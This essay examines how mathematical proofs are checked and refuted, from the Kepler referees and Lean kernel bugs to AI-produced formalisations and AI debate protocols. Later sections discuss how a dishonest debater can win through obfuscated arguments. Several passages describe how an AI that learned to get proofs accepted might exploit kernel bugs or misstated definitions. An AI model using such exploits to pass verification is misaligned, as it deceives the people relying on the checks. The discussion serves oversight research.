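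The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer work. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal still published a shortened form of the proof in 2005.

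A few successful spot checks could not show that the answers to all 100,000 problems were correct. If errors were independent, each answer would need less than one chance in ten million of being wrong for the whole set to have a 99% chance of being entirely correct. Errors in computer work are not independent, because one faulty program can spoil thousands of answers, and this made it even harder for the referees to know how much their checks had established.

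### Two ways of questioning a proof

Katz had a definite question, and Wiles was the right person to answer it. When Wiles's answer failed, both could see where the proof was incomplete, although neither knew whether the step was false. The Kepler referees checked many parts of Hales's proof and found them sound, but they could not state their remaining doubt as an objection to a particular line, so Hales had nothing to answer.

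The form of the two proofs explains part of this. Most of Wiles's argument was reasoning that another specialist could follow, and Mazur could divide it into chapters that each fitted one person's expertise. A referee can ask why a lemma is true and follow the reasoning, but asking why one of the computer's answers in the Kepler proof is right leads to another calculation.

The three-step protocol would have handled Hales's proof badly too. Alice would win because Bob would have no line to challenge, and the judge would learn only that Bob had found nothing. The referees gave more information, since they reported both how confident they were and what they had been unable to check.

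### How a proof checker replaces the judge

Hales responded to the verdict by starting the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. The project finished in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says the work took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines.

Only a small part of a proof checker's software, the kernel, has to be reliable. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, traces the idea back half a century to Robin Milner, who designed a programming language for the purpose. In Milner's design, a theorem is a kind of object that only the kernel can create. The kernel offers a short list of operations, one for each rule of logic. One of them takes the theorem "A" and the theorem "if A, then B" and returns the theorem "B". Other programs can search for a proof by any method, but they have to call these operations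 to obtain a theorem, so a bug in the search cannot create a false one.

Lean works slightly differently. It stores the whole proof as an object, which the kernel then checks from beginning to end. Other people can therefore write independent kernels to check the same proof again.

The kernel would reject line 5 of the ten-line proof that √4 is irrational, because no sequence of valid operations produces the statement that whenever 4 divides the square of a whole number, it also divides the number. A line's familiarity and its author's reputation have no effect on whether the kernel accepts it. Bob also doesn't need to choose a line, because the kernel can check all of them.

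People can then ignore the proof and look at the statement, the definitions behind it, and the axioms. The formal statement of the Kepler conjecture is short. For any set of points at least 2 apart, which are the centres of spheres of radius 1, there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a ball of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the points. The first term corresponds to Kepler's density, and the second allows for spheres near the boundary.

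Even Flyspeck required some checking by people. The proof checker Isabelle verified a classification of the possible networks of neighbouring spheres, and another, HOL Light, verified most of the rest with that classification as an assumption. Someone had to confirm that the assumption in HOL Light matched the theorem in Isabelle.

### When the kernel is wrong

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted it.

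The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel discarded certain parts of a definition before checking them. A program could put an invalid expression there and obtain a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug that let the same expression through. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix one hour after his report.

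Paulson saw this as an argument against relying on a second checker, since he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He prefers kernels with very few built-in assumptions, from which everything else is derived. The faulty code handled a complicated kind of definition that is built into Lean's kernel, whereas Isabelle constructs such definitions outside its kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported evidence in favour of independent checkers. An OpenAI system had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

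A misleading proof may not need a faulty kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short "proof" that received Lean's usual check marks. It used a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely distant starting point, the function's logical definition returns an empty piece, but the compiled program returned the entire text. The "proof" used both results to derive a contradiction. Listing its axioms in Lean would have revealed an extra one, which allows Lean to accept the results of compiled code.

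De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and one command runs them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that it never accepts a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the guarantee still depends partly on that kernel. But an invalid proof would now have to get past several different kernels, which is much less likely than getting past one.

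Triggering either bug required unusual code that a person trying to write a valid proof would almost never produce. An AI system that has learned to get proofs accepted might produce it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive and recommends the strictest checks for them. A debate protocol likewise has to treat Alice's arguments as possible attempts to deceive.

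### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began leading a project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which people expected to take years. On 7 August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on the same theorem, and the agents finished on 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

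The agents shared a map of statements that showed which ones each proof needed. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent was relying on a claim that the coefficients of certain functions have bounded denominators. After another agent objected, the first worked through an example in which the denominators are p, p², p³ and so on. It gave up its planned proof but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true. Like Heawood, it distinguished a counterexample to a step in the proof (a local one) from a counterexample to the statement being proved (a global one).

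Buzzard tried to compile the code on his own machine and ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not vouch for it until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof passed. In his blog post *FLT* (Xena Project, 2026), he writes that mathematicians learned essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the proof, since he had already been 99.9% sure of Wiles's argument. It did show that AI could formalise thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in less than two weeks.

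The comparison with Flyspeck exaggerates the difference in size, because machine-written proofs can be wordy. Hales mentions one AI formalisation that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after editing. Even so, 11 days is far less than 20 work-years.

Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of the proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that the intermediate results do not always match the papers they come from. For instance, Darmon and colleagues define a modular curve geometrically, while the Lean proof defines it by matching coefficients with solution counts. Other results cover only Frey curves. Asher found no mathematical error, and the final theorem is the right one. But a number theorist who wants to use an intermediate theorem has to read its Lean statement, which may differ from the result usually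 known by that name.

### The 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours.

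Buzzard wrote about the release in November, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He attributes the three retractions to a sign error and notes that none of the retracted papers had Lean code. The retractions do not give an error rate for the other papers without Lean code, because nobody had checked them all.

He says that about 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with Lean code. Later he refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, which is only 40% of 722. Most likely, he is counting papers the first time and theorems the second. There are almost twice as many papers as problems, so two papers may share one formal theorem.

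For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations. Still, a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily have assumed that the code verified the main theorem.

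He recommends asking four questions about any such code:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the statement as given?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A computer can do most of the work on the last three questions, but the first needs somebody who understands both the mathematics and the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from a website that a language model writes, applied all four questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files proved. Thirteen may be too low, because the site was checking its own work.

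### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. No valid proof exists, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually discover the mistake. The statement that Claude proved requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

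A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. If "p and q add up to n" becomes "p + q − n is 0", then 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, only 6 actually equals 3 + 3.

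Such mistakes can be much harder to spot in definitions than in a single line. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not yet in Lean's main library, where experts check them. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional ones on the list. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

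That argument has some force, because the classification is a known theorem and a random error in a definition would probably make the formal version false. It is weaker for a new claim whose truth is unknown, because a proof of the formal version may mean either that the claim is true or that an error in a definition made the formal version too easy to prove.

A formal proof of the right statement can also leave the written proof unchecked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The model found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof of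 the theorem instead of a translation.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of one function to bound m derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it does not establish the lemma as written. They do not claim that the lemma is false, and the formal proof of the main theorem does not need it. But a referee still has to read the paper's own argument to find out whether it works.

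The same thing could happen with Kempe's proof. If a capable AI system were given his 1879 paper and asked for Lean code, it might return a modern proof of the four-colour theorem, with hundreds of cases that Kempe never considered. Lean would accept that proof, even though Kempe's two colour swaps fail on the map of nine countries.

### Debating what a statement means

If Alice has to submit a formal proof, the kernel catches any bad line, so Bob no longer needs to search 13 million lines for one. He can instead argue that the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, is not the claim they are debating.

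Bob can often win that argument with an example. For Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, he gives 0, 0, 0 and 3, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the false version of Goldbach's conjecture, he asks Alice which two primes add up to 20, and the judge sees that her proof gives 3 and 3. Some definitions are much harder to test this way. The largest sporadic group has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so the judge cannot check them one by one to see whether Alice has defined the right group.

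The checker also does not protect against monster-barring. If the definition of a polyhedron required V − E + F = 2, as Schläfli's did in effect, Lean would verify Euler's formula in a line or two, and every step would be correct. Bob would have to persuade the judge that this is not what anyone means by a polyhedron.

The judge can prevent some of this by settling the formal statement before Alice writes her proof, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem. A program called comparator then confirmed that Claude had proved the statement from Lean's main library and not an easier one. This works only if someone can write the claim as a formal statement, and nobody can do that for the 2018 proposal's example, that Bali is a better place for a holiday than Alaska.

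The abc conjecture, by contrast, takes only a few lines to state. If somebody proved it in Lean from the standard axioms, both sides of the dispute over Mochizuki's 2012 papers could accept the theorem without agreeing on any of his definitions, even if they still disagreed about whether those papers had proved it.

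## What made refutation fast, slow or inconclusive

An error in a proof lasts until somebody finds it and other people accept the objection, and either step can take much longer than the other. Mathematicians took 87 years to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and about a day to accept it. Simpson published his counterexample to Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem seven years after the theorem appeared, and Voevodsky took another fifteen years to accept it.

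The second column of this table runs from the publication or announcement of a claim to the first serious objection.

| Case | Time to objection | Was the claim true? | Counterexample | Faulty step | Who had a reason to look | How it closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula, 1811 | None; exceptions were already in print | Not as worded | Global | Becker, 1869 | Hardly anyone; crystals suggested examples | Added conditions and a general formula |
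| Cauchy's sum theorem, 1821 | 5 years | False on the usual reading | Global | Seidel, 1847 | Abel, who needed a similar result | Revised theorem, 1853; historians still disagree |
| Kempe, 1879 | 11 years | True | Local | Heawood, 1890 | Nobody in particular | Kempe conceded; proof in 1976 |
| Grunwald, 1933 | 15 years | False | Local, then global | Wang, 1948 | A seminar studying the proof | Corrected theorem |
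| Jacobian conjecture, 1939 | 87 years | False in three or more variables | Global | No accepted proof to fault | Specialists | Others checked the map within a day |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991 | 7 years | False | Global | Hadzihasanovic, 2020 | Specialists in the field | Voevodsky agreed in 2013 |
| Wiles, 1993 | 2 months | True | None; a gap | Katz, 1993 | An appointed referee | Wiles agreed and found another route |
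| Hsiang, 1993 | 1 year | True | None; several gaps | Critics, by 1994 | A reviewer and a rival | Hsiang never conceded |
| Mochizuki, 2012 | About 6 years | Unknown | None | Named in 2018, disputed | Number theorists | Still open |

Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture is missing because nobody found a serious error in it.

In this small sample, the errors that took longest to find were mostly settled fastest once found. Hardly anyone disputed the counterexamples that Alpöge, Wang and Heawood found. Critics of Cauchy's sum theorem, Hsiang's proof and Mochizuki's proof objected within about six years, but none of those objections settled the matter.

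This pattern may come entirely from the choice of cases. An error seldom gets into a history book if somebody finds it within a week and everyone then agrees that it is an error, so the histories mostly describe errors that were hard to find or hard to settle. In such a sample, the errors that were easy to find will tend to be the ones that were hard to settle, even if the two difficulties are unrelated in mathematics as a whole.

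### The five questions

The first factor was whether the claim's meaning stayed fixed, which it did not in the two oldest cases. Jonquières changed the meaning of "polyhedron" to exclude counterexamples, and Cauchy's "always" could be read in two ways. Kempe's, Grunwald's and Keller's claims were worded precisely, so their defenders could not reinterpret them. The abc conjecture is also worded precisely, but the dispute over it is unresolved because the two sides disagree about a sentence in the proof.

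The second question was whether finding a flaw takes about as much effort as writing the proof. The record shows no steady ratio between the two. In 1798 Adrien-Marie Legendre claimed that 6 is not the sum of two cubes of fractions. Gabriel Lamé pointed out in 1865 that (37/21)³ + (17/21)³ = 6, which is easy to confirm, since 50,653 + 4,913 = 55,566 = 6 × 9,261. Finding this counterexample was not hard either, because trying every denominator up to 21, with every possible numerator for the larger fraction, would have taken fewer than 90 checks. The claim still stood for 67 years, and like the Jacobian conjecture, it survived mainly because nobody searched in the right place.

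A protocol that requires a critic to identify one faulty step works for some of these errors but not others. Heawood, Wang and Katz could point to a place in the proof, and agreement followed quickly. Abel and Simpson could not, and others took 21 and 22 years, respectively, to find where the proofs went wrong. Scholze and Stix did identify a sentence, but nobody can judge it without understanding hundreds of pages.

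The shortest times in the table after an error appeared are for Wiles and Hsiang, whose proofs each had a reader with a reason to attack them. Katz had the job of checking Wiles's chapter, and Hales was working on the problem that Hsiang claimed to have solved. Ordinary refereeing is less thorough. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 journal editors and found that a paper often has only one referee. Referees usually focus on the key passages and anything suspicious, and they consider the author's reputation. In an earlier survey of 13 editors, cited by Greiffenhagen, only half expected referees to check every detail.

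*A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* gives a reason not to worry much about mistakes in published papers. They tend to be in papers that nobody wants to build on, or in important papers that get close scrutiny. Voevodsky's false lemma about presheaves with transfers is an exception, because several groups studied and used it for about seven years without noticing the error. According to the same paper, mathematicians treat a very complicated claim by a reputable author with caution until something confirms it. This describes well how they treated the 1991 theorem and Mochizuki's proof.

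The last factor was whether both sides agreed on the outcome. Kempe and Wiles accepted the objections to their proofs within months, Voevodsky took fifteen years, and Hsiang and Mochizuki never did. The author's agreement matters less when outsiders can check a global counterexample. Nobody needed the people who had published proofs of the Jacobian conjecture to concede.

### Eight more errors

The cases so far are too few to show how long errors usually last. These eight are also well known:

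- Josip Plemelj claimed in 1908 that a certain type of differential equation exists for every prescribed monodromy, which describes how solutions change around singular points. Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989, after 81 years.
- Charles Little claimed in 1900 that all reduced diagrams of a knot have the same writhe, a signed count of crossings. Kenneth Perko found a counterexample in 1974, after 74 years.
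- Henri Dulac published a proof in 1923 that certain systems of equations in the plane have finitely many limit cycles, which are isolated closed paths. Jean Écalle and Yulij Ilyashenko found a gap in about 1980, after 57 years, and filled it in about 1991.
- Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem about inverse limits, a way of combining infinitely many algebraic objects, in 1961. Amnon Neeman found a counterexample in 2002, after 41 years.
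- Severi claimed in 1934 that a space that classifies points on an algebraic surface always has finite dimension. Mumford showed in 1968, after 34 years, that it often does not.
- Max Dehn published a proof in 1910 of a lemma about removing self-crossings from a disc. Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in 1929, after 19 years, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1956.
- Hidehiko Yamabe claimed in 1960 that certain curved spaces can be rescaled to have constant curvature, in one sense of the word. Neil Trudinger found a gap in 1968, after 8 years, and a complete proof followed in 1984.
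- Daniel Biss claimed in 2003 that a combinatorial kind of bundle is equivalent to a geometric one. He published a correction in 2009, after 6 years, but it relied on a paper that Nikolai Mnëv had posted in 2007.

The median survival time is 37.5 years, halfway between Severi's 34 and Roos's 41. Counting Biss's error as lasting only until 2007 does not change the median. The four false claims lasted between 34 and 81 years, and the three true ones between 8 and 57, so these cases show no sign that a false claim is refuted sooner because a counterexample exists.

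The median depends heavily on which errors we include. Six dated errors from earlier sections lasted 15 years or less before somebody found a counterexample or gap: Cauchy's sum theorem (5 years), the 1991 theorem (7), Voevodsky's lemma (7), Kempe's proof (11), Tait's proof (11) and Grunwald's theorem (15). Adding them reduces the median from 37.5 years to 13.

A list of known errors cannot give an error rate, because it does not include the number of sound papers. To estimate the rate, someone would have to choose papers without knowing whether they contained errors and then check them all equally carefully. Such a list also overrepresents famous errors, since people are more likely to remember an error that stood for 81 years than one a colleague caught within hours.

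### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of published mathematics papers that are flawed. Greiffenhagen cites Philip Davis, who wrote in 1972 that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him, partly as a joke, that it was half. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a collection of 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but it has the same problem as the list above.

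AI has made it practical to check many papers without waiting for someone to become suspicious. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five himself. That is roughly one paper in ten, but the error rate in the wider literature may be different, because he chose papers that interested him and does not know what the AI missed.

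One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own paper from 2023. The AI reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain objects incorrectly, though the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish corrections and that many errors are known only to experts. He would like every paper to have a public record of reported mistakes. MathHelm (2026) is a new forum for public discussion of AI-generated papers.

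He also explains why such checks are quick. If someone says a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can verify the error in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A debate judge would benefit from the same difference in time. But the paper may still be wrong when the AI finds no error.

The larger counts are harder to trust. Rivin reports error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in a category that includes history, but gives two different rates for category theory, 6.1% and 0%. The paper also gives two totals for its sample, over 37,000 papers and over 65,000, while the five fields in its table add up to about 49,000. Rivin does not report that people checked a sample of the flags.

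The software found errors in seven papers by Euler, but in four of them its verdict was "both wrong", meaning that its own proof failed too. For one of these, its proposed counterexample used the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and included the claim that the gaps between them are unbounded, although none is larger than 2.

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a collection of papers that its model Gemini 4 had translated into Lean. miho's Czech news item *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* says the collection contains 25,031 papers in mathematics and computer science, 90% of them from 2021 to 2026. 新智元's Chinese report *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) says 1,109 papers carry a note that the AI refuted a key result. That is about 4.4% of 25,031.

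One flagged paper, on Bayesian learning, assumed that a loss function (a measure of how badly a model fits) always reaches a minimum. The AI's counterexample was a loss function that, like e^(−x), keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. Several theorems depended on the assumption, and the AI repaired them by adding it as a condition, a method Lakatos called lemma-incorporation.

A flagged 2025 journal paper on averages in dynamical systems may have more serious problems. It states that certain averages approach 1, but in the AI's example their real part stays at ½. The AI repaired that argument but found several other problems it could not fix.

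The 4.4% is not an error rate either. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that although Lean has checked the proofs, people still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers. The AI may have overlooked a condition or worked from an old version, and some of the papers had never been peer reviewed. According to 新智元, the project had not yet contacted the authors.

Checking a sample of flags by hand would help. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for machine-learning papers, and people confirmed 83.2% of the 316 flags they checked. Someone would also have to decide which errors matter. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding errors in mathematics papers, says that models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, because either may involve only a couple of symbols.

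Bordg (2021), in *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?*, thinks the real problem is that peer review can no longer keep up. He describes a proof as instructions that readers can follow to reproduce the result. A mistake makes this impossible, and a serious gap makes it harder, especially for readers less used to filling in details. On this view, a proof checker reproduces the result once for everybody. Bordg notes that Hales's team corrected hundreds of small errors while formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Counting all of them in an error rate would make a sound theorem look badly flawed.

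When people reproduce a result from memory and habit, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than Bordg suggests. Whaples, for example, produced his own flawed proof of Grunwald's false theorem. A reader who expects a theorem to hold may fill a gap in the proof with the same mistake the author made.

### Two quick refutations

In November 2015 László Babai, a computer scientist in Chicago, announced a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Harald Helfgott spent months studying the proof to lecture on it in Paris and found a mistake in the analysis of the running time. The algorithm was still faster than earlier ones, but not as fast as Babai had claimed. Babai withdrew the claim on 4 January 2017. Three days later he found a replacement for the step that had caused the problem, and on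 9 January he restored the claim.

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards rely on such problems being hard even for quantum computers, so many experts read the paper immediately. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the last of the algorithm's nine steps. Chen confirmed the error on 18 April, said he did not know how to fix it, and withdrew the main claim.

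Only Chen's error was quick to find. Babai's went undetected for about 14 months, longer than Hsiang's had. But Chen and Babai both accepted the objections almost immediately.

Both proofs described algorithms in language that other specialists already used. Critics could check whether one step produced what the next needed, and neither author could plausibly reply that the critics had misunderstood his theory. Chen's proof had readers within days because the stakes were high. Mochizuki's proof attracted attention for the same reason, but his readers first had to learn a new theory, and years passed before anyone publicly named a faulty step.

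### Prover and Skeptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), explains proof as a dialogue between two characters, Prover and Skeptic. It works roughly like this:

1. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises. Skeptic need not believe them.
2. Prover puts forward further statements and claims that each follows from what Skeptic has already granted.
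3. Skeptic can accept a statement, ask why it follows, or give a counterexample to the step or to the whole argument.
4. Prover succeeds by reaching the conclusion with no objection left unanswered.

Every step of a proof has to hold without exception, because Skeptic needs only one counterexample. Proofs also come in small steps, because if a step is too big, Skeptic asks why it follows and Prover has to break it up.

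Prover tries to get the argument through, and Skeptic tries to stop it. But Dutilh Novaes thinks they also cooperate at a higher level, because both want a sound proof that a reader can understand. A Skeptic who accepted everything or never stopped objecting would be useless. A written proof usually has no Skeptic present, so the author has to anticipate objections.

Wiles and Katz fit the account almost perfectly. Katz asked Wiles why steps in the proof followed, and the one answer that failed exposed the gap. Deligne similarly checked every step of Voevodsky's lectures. Heawood cooperated in another way, by proving the weaker five-colour theorem.

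Kapranov and Voevodsky gave critics less help. Their proof was so brief that critics had few written steps to question, which probably delayed the search for the faulty step by years. Help from the author made no difference to the Jacobian conjecture, because anyone could check Alpöge's map. An author's help matters most when a critic asks why a step follows, because the author may be the only person who can answer.

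Mochizuki's case is the hardest for Dutilh Novaes's account of proof as a dialogue. His critics travelled a long way to question him, and he spent five days answering. They still did not reach agreement, because the two sides could not agree on which simplifications the critics, in the role of Skeptic, were allowed to make. The dialogue requires both players to accept the same premises and rules, and goodwill does not guarantee that they will.

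Authors also cannot always play Skeptic to their own proofs, even with a coauthor. Kempe rewrote his proof twice without noticing that the two colour swaps can interfere with each other. Kapranov and Voevodsky discussed a criticism close to Simpson's and convinced each other that it did not apply.

A zero-sum debate has the same opposition but no shared aim. If Bob asked Alice the question that Katz asked Wiles, a truthful answer could lose her the debate, so she would have a reason to give a long, confident one instead. The rules could require her to answer, and even to break a disputed step into smaller ones, but they could not make her want Bob to find the gap.

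## Hidden flaws in the theory of debate protocols

Debate rules can reward Bob for finding a gap, but he still has to be able to find it. The 2018 theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Later work drops this assumption and gives fairly exact results about which arguments an opponent can still test when nobody knows where the flaw is, and a long mathematical proof is close to the hardest kind to test.

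### What a perfect debate can settle

Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. Alice claims that the player who goes first can always win. The game can be played in 223,317 ways, but the judge only has to watch Alice and Bob play once, with Alice going first, and see who takes the last match.

Alice's claim is true because she can take one match and then always leave a multiple of four. Formally, there is a first move such that for every reply there is a second move, and so on, until Alice takes the last match. Alice chooses at each "there is", and Bob chooses at each "for every".

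Irving and colleagues classify debates by the number of these turns. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can settle the questions in a class called P. If Alice may offer one piece of evidence for it to check, it can settle the larger class NP, and each further turn takes it to a higher class. With a polynomial number of turns, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that can be settled using polynomial memory. The proof is short because a standard theorem lets us write any PSPACE question as a chain of "there is" and "for every" statements with an easy check at the end. The debaters take turns choosing a value for each statement, and the judge does the check.

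The result depends on perfect play. If Alice doesn't know the trick and starts by taking two matches, Bob can take three, leave 16 and win. The judge would then reject a true claim.

A computer can easily work out perfect play for 21 matches, but nobody knows a practical way to do it for PSPACE questions in general. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano explain that if the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which have a written proof that a fast program using random numbers can check. These are roughly the conclusions the debaters could have verified themselves.

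### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An obfuscated argument, in Barnes and Christiano's sense, has a false conclusion, and both debaters know it. A few of its steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which, and there are so many steps that random checks would almost never find a wrong one.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number is not prime without looking for its factors. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. Finding the factors of a number like RSA-2048 is so much harder that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty.

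Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and argues:

1. No number from 2 to X divides RSA-2048.
2. No number above X and below RSA-2048 divides it.
3. So RSA-2048 is prime.

Bob knows from a quick test that line 1 or line 2 is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and reach the smaller factor after about a thousand rounds.

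Bob can offer his own argument, consisting of the test and a proof that it works. Alice can then reply, as he did to her, that one of his steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be right, but so will almost every step in Alice's. According to Barnes and Christiano, their rules can distinguish the two cases only if the judge checks enough of the honest argument to be confident it has no flaw. If the judge can check that much, the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full instead of debating.

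Simpson was in a similar position in 1998, with good reason to reject a theorem but no faulty line to name.

### Writing out every step

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win using little more computing power than it takes to answer the question, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate, and the three-step protocol from the first section is its simplest form. Bob can check every step because each is small enough for a person to judge and he can predict what that person would say.

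The theory also covers steps on which people disagree. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of a review of caffeine and learning because she thinks its method is flawed. She has to estimate what share of people would agree with her, say 75%. If Bob challenges the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The final answer must not be too sensitive to such estimates, since errors of one in a thousand can add up over a thousand steps.

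The sample size grows with the square of K, a number that measures how sensitive the final answer is, but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, a single dispute takes millions of answers even when K is 1.

A more basic restriction is that Alice must be able to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why an AI system might not be able to. Suppose it answers a question in a million steps, each relying on a shortcut it learned in training. If justifying one shortcut to a person takes another million steps, the full argument has a trillion. Alice writes only about two million if she expands just the step that Bob disputes. But Bob has to choose that step from the million, and if neither debater can tell which shortcut gave a false answer, he has the same problem as in the RSA-2048 debate.

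Published proofs such as Kapranov and Voevodsky's have a similar short form. Kempe's proof would have suited doubly-efficient debate much better. To write it out in full, Kempe would have had to state that the second wall is still there after the first swap, and Bob could have tested that line on a small map.

### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw:

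1. Alice breaks her claim into parts.
2. Bob says how likely each part is to be true.
3. Alice picks a part for which she thinks Bob's figure is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the part she picked, until it is small enough for the judge to decide.

Alice scores when Bob's figures at one level contradict his figure from the previous level and she predicted the direction of his error. At the end, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's figures.

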